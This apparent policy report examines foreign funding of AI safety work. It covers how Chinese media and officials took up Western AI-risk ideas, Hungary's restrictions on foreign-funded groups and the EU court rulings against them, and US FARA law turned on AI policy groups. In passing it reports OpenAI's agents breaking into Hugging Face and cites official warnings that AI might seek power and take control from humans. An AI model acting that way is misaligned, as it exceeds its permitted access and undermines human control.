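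One reader replied that most of this was an argument against mass publicity rather than translation. Small groups needed something to read in their own language, the reader said, and could use a translation without advertising it. The reader added that the ideas would keep changing, so a movement that waited for the final version would never translate anything. A member of the German-speaking branch, however, agreed with Todd from experience, saying that German newspapers had continued to treat the movement as a charity for donors and to quote Singer's views on infanticide.

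Todd's evidence that publicity was unnecessary was fairly weak. He cited a survey in which more people had joined the movement through personal contacts than through the media. But most of those people probably lived in countries where books and articles about it already existed, and he conceded that media coverage might have helped some of the personal referrals.

People who favour moving faster argue that delay also does harm, and does more as the danger grows. Open Philanthropy's 2022 advertisement suggests that the largest donor had decided not to wait, at least in some languages. Todd wrote when a few years of quiet preparation seemed acceptable. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that its indices of frontier AI risk had risen several-fold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. If risks can rise that fast, Chinese developers may make important decisions long before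 a group of 100 people has finished testing which terms to use.

The AI Frontiers study complicates both positions. It covers 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI, a discussion that no foreign donor needed to arrange. Two of the essays, *AI 2027* and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, probably reached more than a million readers each. The Chinese writers took no position in 85 per cent of the pieces, and many treated the dangers as serious.

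Chinese editors also adapted the essays for their audience. Only 43 per cent of the pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, although all four essays dwell on it. A financial news service published nearly the whole of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. Because the ideas reach Chinese readers anyway, Western donors can't keep those readers from forming a first impression, and a lack of foreign outreach does less harm than its critics fear. The study measured what editors published, so it doesn't show how many readers changed their minds.

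By late 2026 American companies were probably doing more to shape that impression than any philanthropist. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reports that in September Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared post from the same month, in which a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. A foreign foundation with money from AI shares would have trouble persuading him that its motives were different.

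Todd's advice on mass publicity still looks sound. He also recommended early personal contact with a few well-chosen people, so his advice gives donors no reason to stay away altogether. Concordia AI resembles what he hoped for, an organisation run by people who know both the Chinese institutions and the Western arguments. A sceptical forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, describes something closer to what he feared, online forums where people, mostly expatriates, repeat Western ideas in English. Both descriptions can be true, because the researchers at Tsinghua or the Shanghai laboratory do not need those forums.

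### Official warnings about severe risk

In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), the China analyst Kyle Chan argues that Chinese leaders will act on large-scale AI risks when they see them as China's own problem, and that foreign demands won't achieve this. He draws on the example of climate policy. China joined international climate science at the start, in 1988, but resisted binding commitments for years, and some commentators called climate change a Western plot to slow its development. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying the effects on China, and their 2006 report found that climate change already threatened the country's food supply and ecosystems. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan, and the talk of a plot stopped.

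AI policy documents show a similar movement, though over a much shorter period.

| Date | Document or statement | Severe-risk content |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, from the Chinese government | AI should always remain under human control |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, from a national standards committee | Future AI might seek power and try to take control from humans |
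| September 2025 | Version 2.0 of the framework | A new principle on preventing loss of control |
| November 2025 | Government white paper on arms control | Risks from combining AI with chemicals that have military uses |
| March 2026 | Annual report of the state planning agency | A call to speed up work on a system for preventing and controlling AI safety risks |
| September 2026 | Warning from the AI regulator, followed by version 3.0 of the framework | The regulator warned of loss of control and of biological risks from AI |
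| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal | An "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival |

These texts carry very different weight. The framework is guidance, and *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says the *Qiushi* article may not mark a change in policy. It also reports that Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI regulation, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slower development. The planning agency's wording, quoted in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), is only slightly more specific than the brief reference a year earlier.

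Other official work gives severe risks a lower priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in late 2025 that humans could lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. When the authorities began building a safety benchmark in 2026, they aimed it at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen's South China Morning Post article *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). Confidence in the state's power may partly explain this. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) opens with a scenario in which Beijing could respond to a rogue AI system by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible.

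Foreign ideas best explain the earliest severe warning. No model in September 2024 could plausibly have seized control from humans, so the standards committee can't have based that scenario on how existing systems behaved. Western researchers had discussed such a takeover for years, and China had signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, which warned of possible "catastrophic" harm.

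However, Chinese scientists had to bring those ideas into official documents. A national expert committee under Tsinghua professor Xue Lan had already made "safe and controllable" AI one of its governance principles in 2019. According to AI Frontiers, Sheehan's research suggests that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers digest international debates and feed them into the regulatory process. Many of the domestic experts also have foreign contacts. Xue and Zeng both took part in a US Senate panel in 2026. We therefore can't treat domestic scientists and foreign contact as rival causes.

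The capabilities of new models probably explain why the warnings became more frequent in 2026. In April of that year Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that in May Chinese experts discussing a new dialogue with Washington cited Mythos and the International AI Safety Report. The safety report is an international scientific review with a British government secretariat, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as a contributor. The warnings of September and November came after these events.

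They also came while Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were negotiating over AI, so diplomacy may have contributed. A Biden administration official recalled in ChinaTalk that Beijing at first had no interest in discussing the subject, but changed its approach after realising that the world expected the two most powerful countries to lead and that talking carried little risk.

Domestic ownership therefore explains how ideas about severe risk gained acceptance in China better than it explains where they came from. The same is true of climate. China had taken part in international climate science for almost two decades before the 2006 report, and the Energy Foundation had been funding projects in China since 1999. Foreign contact, and perhaps foreign money, helped Chinese experts reach conclusions that their government later accepted as its own. On AI, there is reasonably good evidence that foreign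 ideas had an influence, but no comparable evidence that foreign grants did. A small grant could still have mattered without leaving a public record.

### Travel and foreign ties

Independent researchers can still meet their American counterparts. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reports that a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. People who build China's best models have had less freedom to travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained by the US government. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. University staff can usually travel, but need their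 employer's approval for work trips abroad.

The United States also restricts travel by Chinese researchers. Since 2020 it has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it believes support China's military. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. A safety researcher from a technical university could have permission from China to attend a workshop in California and still be refused entry to the United States.

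These limits make a fellowship in London or Singapore more practical than one in Berkeley. Because of them, foreign donors will also find it easier to meet policy specialists than the company engineers who know how the strongest Chinese models behave.

Researchers with ties to both China and the West can attract suspicion from both. Tse advises the World AI Conference on governance, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and serves as an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, an official body. He is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI and a former adviser to the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit. These roles help him reach Chinese officials and Western laboratories. But critics of Energy Foundation China used its leaders' ties to the Chinese government as evidence against it, and they could make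 the same argument about a grant to Concordia AI.

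## Hungary: restrictions inside the European Union

Russia could ignore the European Court of Human Rights with few consequences, but Hungary belongs to the European Union, whose Court of Justice can fine member states that disobey its judgments. Hungary also relies on EU money. If outside courts can protect foreign-funded groups anywhere, they should be able to do so in Hungary.

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party governed from 2010 until May 2026. For most of that time it held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution.

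### The 2014 raids

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein give money to poorer EU members through the EEA and Norway Grants. Governments administer most of the money, but part of it goes to non-profits through a civil fund with an independent operator. In Hungary, four foundations led by the environmental foundation Ökotárs ran the fund and had about €13.5 million to distribute.

In spring 2014 the government accused Ökotárs of favouring groups close to a small green opposition party. It sent state auditors to the four foundations and dozens of their grantees, over Norway's objection that Hungary had no right to audit money that wasn't its own. On 8 September police raided the offices of Ökotárs and one of its partners and took documents and computers. The tax authority then tried to suspend the foundations' tax numbers.

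A Budapest court ruled in January 2015 that the search had been unlawful. In October the authorities closed the criminal investigation without charging anyone. By then the foundations had faced more than a year of inspections, hearings and hostile headlines.

### The 2017 label

In June 2017 parliament passed a law requiring groups that received more than 7.2 million forints (about €23,000) a year from abroad to register as "organisations in receipt of support from abroad" (Agence Europe, *Hungarian law on civil society organisations receiving funding from abroad*). They also had to display that status on their websites and publications and name their larger donors. Sports clubs and religious bodies were exempt. A court could eventually dissolve a group that kept refusing to comply.

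The law used milder wording than Russia's "foreign agent", but it applied whether or not an organisation was politically active. An AI laboratory that paid one researcher from an American grant would have had to register even if it never mentioned government policy.

Several leading human rights groups openly refused to register, and the authorities didn't punish them. Some of the harm came from other public bodies. In 2020 the Hungarian agency that handled the EU's Erasmus+ education programme denied a grant to a human rights education group in Pécs because it had not registered.

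The European Commission, the EU's executive, sued Hungary, and the Court of Justice ruled against the law on 18 June 2020 in case C-78/18. The judges began with the free movement of capital, under which EU treaties forbid unjustified restrictions on moving money between member states, including donations. The law treated a gift from Vienna differently from one from Budapest, and the label and the publication of names could deter foreign donors. The free movement of capital also covers money from outside the EU, unlike most of the other economic freedoms, so an American foundation's grant had the same basic protection as an Austrian one.

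Hungary argued that the public needed to know who was paying for groups that might influence public life. The judges accepted that informing the public could be a legitimate aim. But the law covered every group above the threshold, whether or not it had any real influence, and so treated all foreign money as suspect. Hungary also invoked public security, but this required it to show a genuine and serious threat to society, and it offered only general fears.

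Because Hungary was restricting an EU freedom, it also had to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court held that freedom of association includes being able to seek and use funds, and that the law made this harder by stigmatising the groups. Publishing donors' names also interfered with their privacy.

The judgment did not rule out a narrower law. A register limited to organisations with a large influence on public debate might be lawful, and it could cover an AI safety group that ran national campaigns on American money. A technical laboratory would have a much stronger case for being excluded from the register.

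### Central European University

Soros founded Central European University (CEU) in 1991 to train graduate students from former communist countries. It taught in Budapest but was also accredited in the United States, and its American degrees attracted many of its roughly 1,500 students.

In April 2017 parliament amended the higher education law within about a week. Universities from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) could award their degrees in Hungary only if Hungary had signed an agreement with their home country. Every foreign university also had to teach in its home country, and Central European University (CEU) had no campus in its home country, the United States.

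CEU arranged to teach some courses at Bard College in New York, and the state government was willing to make an agreement, but Hungary never signed it. In December 2018 CEU announced that it would move its US-accredited teaching to Vienna, where classes began the following autumn. It kept some research in Budapest.

The law also applied to McDaniel College, a small American college with a Budapest campus. That campus stayed open after Hungary signed an agreement with McDaniel's home state of Maryland. The cases differ slightly because McDaniel already taught in Maryland. But once CEU had its courses at Bard, it mainly lacked Hungary's signature on an agreement.

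The Court of Justice ruled for the Commission on 6 October 2020, in case C-66/18. The case did not concern capital, and EU treaties give an American university no general right to set up in Hungary, so the judges relied on the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization treaty. Hungary had promised under that agreement to treat foreign providers of higher education no worse than its own. The EU is also a party to the agreement and is responsible for breaches by its members, so the court held that the agreement's commitments formed part of EU law.

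Hungary had reserved the right to require a licence for schools, but the court found that this did not cover the demand for an intergovernmental agreement. Hungary said it was protecting public order and preventing fraud. The court found that Hungary had not shown a real threat, and that the condition was arbitrary for a university already operating lawfully in the country because the agreement depended on the government's political will.

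The requirement that foreign universities teach in their home country also broke the trade commitment. When applied to universities from other EU states, it breached their freedom to set up and provide services across borders. Both conditions violated academic freedom, which in the court's view covers how a university is organised as well as what its staff may say.

This judgment would probably help an AI safety institute less than C-78/18 would. The trade argument succeeded because Hungary had made a specific commitment on higher education. An institute that sold no courses or services would have to rely mainly on the free movement of capital.

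### The 2018 tax and criminal offence

In June 2018 parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to organise help for asylum seekers who did not qualify for protection. A month later it imposed a 25 per cent tax on money for activities "facilitating immigration", a phrase broad enough to cover publicity that portrayed migration positively.

CEU responded that August by suspending its courses for refugees and its administration of an EU-funded research grant on migration policy, although nobody had sent it a tax bill. A vague tax on one subject was enough to stop research on it, at least for a time. A tax on "activities hindering technological development" could affect AI safety in the same way.

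The Court of Justice ruled against the criminal offence in November 2021. According to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), the tax and a criminal provision that deters people from giving asylum seekers legal help remained in force in July 2026, but the authorities did not apply them.

### The Sovereignty Protection Office

Parliament repealed the labelling law in spring 2021, after the Commission had begun the procedure that leads to fines. The new law let the State Audit Office examine larger groups, whether their money was foreign or Hungarian. It was a clear improvement on the labelling law, because the auditors' yearly summaries have named no groups. Hungarian groups still challenged it at the Constitutional Court in December 2021, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, reported that they were still waiting for a decision.

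In December 2023 parliament created the Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate people and organisations suspected of serving foreign interests. It opened in February 2024 and soon began investigating the Hungarian branch of Transparency International and the investigative news site Átlátszó. The office could demand any information, pass it to other authorities and publish accusations, but it could not fine anyone or close an organisation. Its targets could not ask a court to review the investigation or the report.

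Átlátszó sued over a report by the office. In December 2025 a Budapest court found that the office had wrongly accused Átlátszó of spying and spreading disinformation, but an appeal court quashed that judgment in May 2026 and sent the case back.

In May 2025 a Fidesz deputy introduced a bill on "transparency in public life" that would have given the office much more power. The office could have put foreign-funded groups on a watchlist and frozen their grants pending review, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026*. Listed groups would also have lost the right to receive the 1 per cent of income tax that Hungarians can assign to a charity. Tens of thousands of people protested, and in early June Fidesz postponed the vote until the autumn. Its parliamentary leader said the party agreed on the aim but was still debating the means. The vote never took place, and the bill is no longer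 before parliament.

The Commission also took the 2023 law to the Court of Justice. On 12 February 2026 Juliane Kokott, one of the advocates general who advise the judges, concluded that Hungary had broken EU law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-829/24* (2026), she accepted that a state may defend its democratic debate against foreign manipulation, but found some of the office's powers disproportionate to that aim. She also found that restricting activities because they had foreign support infringed the free movement of capital, and that the threat of an accusatory report could make journalists censor themselves and make it harder for associations to raise money.

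Her opinion doesn't bind the court. The Commission listed the case as pending in July 2026, and *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), a timeline that runs to mid-August, records no judgment. The court can still rule even though the office no longer exists, because it judges a member state's conduct as of a deadline the Commission set before suing. A ruling would now matter mainly to other EU governments thinking of creating a similar body.

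### What the 2026 election changed

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, giving it the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. Fidesz had written the Sovereignty Protection Office into the constitution, and parliament removed that provision on 15 June. It voted to abolish the office on 30 June, by 135 votes to 44 with six abstentions. Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026) reports that the justice ministry took over the office's assets but not its functions. The office closed on 15 July.

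The Commission says that officials stopped using hostile rhetoric about independent groups after the election. In June, prosecutors dropped charges against the organisers of two Pride marches. But as of July, the 2018 tax, the criminal provision and the 2021 audit law had not been repealed. Tisza had promised in its election programme to repeal laws that restrict and stigmatise civil society groups. Until it does, a later government could apply them again without parliament's approval.

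### How much the courts helped

| Measure | When the harm began | What the courts did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raids over Norwegian grants | September 2014 | Hungarian court ruled the search unlawful, January 2015 | Authorities closed the case, October 2015 |
| Foreign-funding label | June 2017 | EU judgment, June 2020 | Repeal, spring 2021 |
| Higher education law | April 2017 | EU judgment, October 2020 | CEU had already moved its teaching in 2019 |
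| Criminal offence | June 2018 | EU judgment, November 2021 | Provision still in force in July 2026, but unused |
| 25 per cent tax | August 2018 | No EU judgment | Still in force in July 2026, but unused |
| Sovereignty Protection Office | February 2024 | EU case pending in summer 2026 | Abolition after the election, July 2026 |

The EU judgments in the table came at least three years after the laws they ruled against. By the time CEU won, it had leased buildings, moved staff and enrolled students in Vienna, where it had been teaching for a year. The Court of Justice can order a government to suspend a law while a case is pending, but it made no such order for CEU or for the groups facing the label.

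Even a successful court case could not undo the intimidation. *The EU Commission has blinked first*, an opinion article in EUobserver, argued that the first two laws continued to have a chilling effect after the court struck them down. The article is partisan, but the Commission's report supports it. Hungarian groups told the Commission that some of them had stopped applying for certain foreign funds, returned or refused grants they had already won, dropped activities or toned down their criticism. They may have been reacting to the new office more than to the old laws.

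The courts still gave foreign-funded groups some protection. The government never dissolved a group for refusing the label, and the pending EU case is a plausible reason. It also replaced the label with a milder measure, which Russia never did. The judgments probably made the 2025 bill riskier for the government too, since the Commission could have used them as precedent to challenge it. The EU court limited what the government could put into law, but the campaign against foreign-funded groups continued until an election ended it.

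The EU also withheld money, which hurt some of the people it was supposed to help. Orbán's government had transferred most state universities to "public interest trusts", often with politicians on their boards. In December 2022 EU governments barred these trusts from new EU funding. Researchers at the universities lost access to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, though few of them had chosen the transfer. The new government is phasing out the trusts, and those that run universities are due to be gone by August 2027.

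### Norway's civil fund

Norway suspended most of its grants to Hungary in 2014 and resumed them after an agreement at the end of 2015. The next round of the EEA and Norway Grants offered Hungary €214.6 million, including roughly €11 million for civil society. The donors insisted on an operator independent of the government, and the two sides had until July 2021 to appoint one. Ökotárs came first in an open competition, but the government rejected it. Norway would not let the government choose another operator, and Hungary lost the entire €214.6 million.

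Német (2026), in *Kármán András kezet rázott Jens Stoltenberggel, megerősítették a 93 milliárdos Norvég Alap-megállapodást*, gives the same explanation, that Orbán's government did not want independent organisations handing out the grants. The government gave up about €20 for every €1 it kept from those organisations. This case contradicts a common assumption among donors that a government will tolerate a little independent funding to get a large aid package.

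The independent groups lost their €11 million, but they might have received little of it if the government had chosen the operator. The Commission found that the state's own funds for civil society, worth about €72 million in 2025, favoured organisations aligned with the government. The refusal probably hurt other Hungarians more, because the remaining €200 million or so would have funded areas such as research, health care and Roma inclusion. Norway could reply that if it had agreed, every other government in the scheme could have demanded the same.

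Talks restarted after the election. On 26 October 2026 the two countries signed an agreement worth more than €254 million, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway resumes cooperation with Hungary through the EEA and Norway Grants* (2026). By then Hungarian groups had gone about ten years without a new round of Norwegian civil grants. Few small organisations could withstand a delay that long, although a foreign state could.

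### Depending on one prominent donor

CEU's trouble came mostly from its connection with Soros. From 2015 the government accused him of plotting to bring migrants into Europe, and in 2017 it put his face on billboards across the country. The accusation had little to do with CEU's research, and good academic work did not protect the university. Soros's Open Society Foundations moved their Budapest office to Berlin in 2018.

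CEU also survived because of Soros, whose large endowment let it pay for a move to nearby Vienna that would have bankrupted most universities. Its American accreditation kept its degrees valid there. An AI safety institute in Budapest funded by two-year grants from Coefficient would be just as exposed to one donor's reputation but would have no such endowment. Moskovitz is far less famous in Hungary than Soros, but a government with friendly newspapers could change that within months.

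Adding other foreign donors would help if the main one withdrew. It would not have prevented the 2017 label, which applied to all foreign money above the threshold, and it might not have changed how the public saw an institute that one billionaire had founded. Income from within Hungary would be more useful. The Commission notes that independent groups have become better at raising small donations and attracting the 1 per cent of income tax that taxpayers can assign to them, although most still depend on foreign donors and the 2025 bill would have denied the tax money to listed groups.

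Domestic funding does not guarantee independence either. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences was a national institution funded mainly by Hungarian public money, but in 2019 the government moved the Academy's research institutes to a new body over which the government had much more influence. This makes it harder to blame Soros's money for the wider loss of academic independence in Hungary, since the government also restructured research that he had never paid for.

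The most useful precaution an institute could copy from CEU is to register a second legal entity in another country before it needs one. The entity would need to be able to employ staff, hold grants and keep the institute's data, and the institute would need enough reserves to cover a year of moving. This protects the institute more than the local field, because researchers with families, Hungarian-language teaching or jobs at a state university can't easily follow an employer to Vienna.

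## The United States: foreign-influence law turned on AI policy groups

The United States has no law like India's or Hungary's, so American charities can take donations from abroad without permission, a special bank account or a public label. Such a law would have little effect on AI safety funding there anyway, because most of the donors are American. Whether a group must register under FARA, the main federal law on foreign influence, depends on whom it acts for, so a group can accept foreign money for decades without having to register. Even so, since 2024 members of Congress have asked the Justice Department to use FARA against a British AI governance institute and against American opponents of data centres.

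### What makes someone a foreign agent

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) applies only if someone acts at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control, and the action is of a kind the law lists.

Almost any foreign person or organization can be a "foreign principal" under FARA. FARA.us, a law firm's information site, lists foreign governments, political parties, companies and associations. Individuals abroad also count, including American citizens who have made their home in another country.

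A request from a foreign principal can be enough to make someone its agent. In 1982 a federal appeals court, ruling on an American group that raised money for Irish republicans, placed "request" somewhere between a command and a plea. The law firm Covington's handbook, *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026), warns that a person can be an agent without being paid. An American may have to register after a foreign organisation merely asks for help setting up meetings with officials or for advice on how to influence US policy. The request can also come through an American intermediary. According to King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century*, a person can become a foreign agent by acting for a US organisation that a foreign principal supervises or funds.

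The list covers political activities, work as a publicist or political consultant, raising or handing out money for the principal, and representing it before federal officials. "Political activities" include anything a person does to influence the government, or any section of the American public, on US policy. An opinion article on AI regulation would qualify. Read literally, the clause on handing out money could cover an American intermediary that distributes a foreign donor's AI safety grants, even if it never mentions policy.

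The law exempts people who engage only in genuine religious, academic or scientific pursuits or the fine arts. A laboratory that studied deception in AI models for a foreign foundation should qualify, but it would lose the exemption if it also campaigned for a law on the foundation's behalf. A group that does both kinds of work might therefore put them in separate legal entities. The law also exempts private commerce, legal representation and activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest. Lobbyists for a private foreign client can usually register under the milder Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary.

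### When a grant creates an agent

Suppose an Estonian foundation (a foreign principal) gives a research group in Texas $300,000 to study how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. A year later the group's director tells Senate staff that such tests should be mandatory, which is a political activity. If the foundation did not ask for the meeting and had no say in the message, the director was speaking for the group and is not the foundation's agent, even if the grant paid the director's salary.

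Different grant terms could change the answer.

| Term in the grant agreement | Likely position under FARA |
|---|---|
| Report each year on spending and results | Doesn't make the group an agent for political work |
| Publish the findings in a journal | Probably covered by the scientific exemption |
| "Engage policymakers" with the findings | Uncertain, and riskier the more specific the donor is |
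| Support a named bill, or meet named senators before a vote | Probably a request for political activity |
| Get the donor's approval for policy papers | Evidence of direction or control |

Informal messages can matter as much as the grant agreement. If the foundation's programme officer later emails the director to suggest talking to a particular senator, the email could count as a request even if the agreement never mentioned politics. A group can ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion first. FARA.us indexes 199 published opinions, but Covington finds many of them too short or too heavily redacted to apply to other situations.

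### The letter about the Centre for the Governance of AI

In a letter of 21 November 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Attorney General Merrick Garland that the Centre for the Governance of AI should register under FARA (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Centre, a British non-profit, was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco that week with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz also pointed out that the Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington, and that it seemed to have helped shape draft federal guidance on the misuse of AI models.

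Cruz presented the conference as part of a European attempt to impose regulation and censorship on American companies. The committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, adds that copying Europe would hurt the technology industry in Texas, his home state. But little of the Centre's work was secret. Cruz's evidence of the lobbying came from the Centre's own annual report, and the US government had accepted the Centre into its official consortium on AI safety.

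Cruz also misreads the act in his letter. He suggests that an organisation must register if a foreign principal finances it and it engages in political activities. In the act, the words about financing describe an intermediary who makes a request, and the person who carries out the request must register. Cruz also calls the Centre a foreign principal and then demands that it register, although that duty falls on a principal's agents.

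Cruz's complaint would have been stronger if he had limited it to lobbying. If the Centre is a foreign principal, employees who lobby for it in Washington need an exemption, and Cruz is right that the academic exemption would not cover lobbying. Registering under the Lobbying Disclosure Act might have been enough, as long as the British government was not the main beneficiary. Cruz's best evidence that it was the main beneficiary was the Centre's research collaborations with the British institute, but these don't show that the institute asked the Centre to lobby.

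The letter contains nothing about the Centre's donors. The Centre had some American funding, from Open Philanthropy, but this didn't help because Cruz objected to where the Centre and its leaders were based. He asked for the department's records on the Centre by 12 December. No public enforcement followed.

### Fewer prosecutions, but more interest in non-profits

Pam Bondi, Garland's successor, initially made FARA less threatening. In February 2025 she limited criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage and disbanded a task force on foreign influence. Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026), in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, call the reduced emphasis on enforcement the theme of 2025.

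President Trump partly reversed this in September 2025 with a memorandum telling agencies to investigate non-governmental organisations, and Americans living abroad or with close foreign ties, for FARA violations. Meanwhile, prosecutors continued with some older cases. A jury convicted David Rivera, a former Republican congressman, in May 2026. Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* describes the charge as secretly lobbying, for millions of dollars, for Venezuelan interests tied to the Maduro government. But in October the Justice Department halted its prosecution of a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*. Both cases concerned alleged secret work for a foreign government, which is very different from a research grant.

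### Data centres and the Senate panel

The claims of foreign influence in 2026 were mostly about data centres. Many Americans object to new ones because of electricity prices, water use and strain on the grid. In December 2025 more than 230 organisations signed a letter demanding a national moratorium. The best-known signatories were environmental and left-wing groups. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a moratorium in March 2026. AI safety groups worry about other things, such as losing control of AI, and many would accept a new data centre if its owner tested its models properly.

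Sanders brought the two causes together on 29 April, when he held a panel in the Capitol on "the existential threat of AI". Two of the four speakers were Chinese: Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who is also a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue said talk of a US-China AI race was inaccurate and proposed "safe zones" in which the two countries could cooperate on safety.

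The panel gave critics only a weak link between Beijing and people who wanted to stop American data centres, because Sanders had introduced his bill a month earlier and both men spoke openly at his invitation. Xue's ties to his government are also a reason to talk to him, since an independent critic in Beijing could do little to persuade Chinese officials to cooperate.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three channels

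On 18 May, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) called the panel the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. The institute is a think tank that favours rapid expansion of American computing infrastructure. The report describes three channels of influence.

The first channel is state media. Chinese outlets such as CGTN and China Daily have blamed American data centres for higher electricity bills, and Russia's RT has promoted campaigns to ban them in several states. The Chinese government, meanwhile, pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. The report also counts Zeng's and Xue's articles and interviews in Chinese state media under this channel.

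The second is a network of American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American who made his fortune in software and lives in Shanghai. The report cites a Fox News estimate that he gave six non-profits about $278 million between 2017 and 2023. The six include The People's Forum, an activist centre in New York, and Tricontinental, a think tank that has criticised US controls on chip exports since 2021. Other groups in the network have supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group that campaigns against data centres. CodePink's co-founder, Jodie Evans, is married to Singham. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the network's groups shared staff and offices, and that their output closely followed Chinese government positions. Singham told the newspaper that he took no instructions from any government or party.

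The third channel is money from foreign billionaires. The report says six foreign-linked charitable organizations have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy. It focuses on the foundations of Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss businessman, and the Swiss-based Oak Foundation, which the British businessman Alan Parker founded. Several of their grantees signed the moratorium letter.

The report does not name any American AI safety group among the suspects. It says that making AI safe should be a top priority, but calls for filtering foreign influence out of the discussion.

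### Congress and the prosecutors

In early June the Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. On 10 June Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. His letter relies mainly on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report. Gooden (2026) and five other House Republicans made a similar request on 21 July, citing two reports by the institute and one by OpenAI.

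Gooden's letter could also affect AI safety groups. In it, he asks the department to examine whether any organisation that publicly advocates on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. Several AI safety groups work on export controls, and they usually favour keeping advanced chips from China, which Beijing opposes.

The inquiries into Singham's network had started earlier and covered much more than AI. The House Ways and Means Committee, which oversees tax law, held a hearing on foreign influence in non-profits in February. In April it joined the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in asking the tax authorities to examine the network. It also sent inquiries to Tricontinental, The People's Forum and the media outlet BreakThrough News.

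In June, Fox News reported that a Manhattan grand jury was investigating Singham for alleged financial crimes and had issued subpoenas. Nomani (2026), in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*, cited sources who said Evans was also a target. Vazquez (2026), in *Communist Elite Neville Roy Singham Investigated for Foreign Agent and Tax Violations*, wrote on a conservative website that the investigation also covered foreign-agent offences.

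On 21 July the Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed Manolo De Los Santos, who runs The People's Forum. Sundaram (2026) reports in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena* that the committee demanded the group's foreign contracts, its communications with Singham and information about its donors and grantees. The committee's chairman said the documents would help expose Chinese influence operations. De Los Santos called the subpoena a political attack on free speech. His group had led protests against immigration enforcement and the war in Gaza, so AI was at most one reason for the committee's interest.

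### The president's posts and the September notice

Trump made the broadest accusation. On 14 September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. In another post, he called people who said AI would destroy the world, and people who opposed data centres in their neighbourhoods, revolutionaries for an evil cause. A few days later he said he would use the criminal and civil justice system to look for bad actors. Klippenstein (2026) collected the posts in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*.

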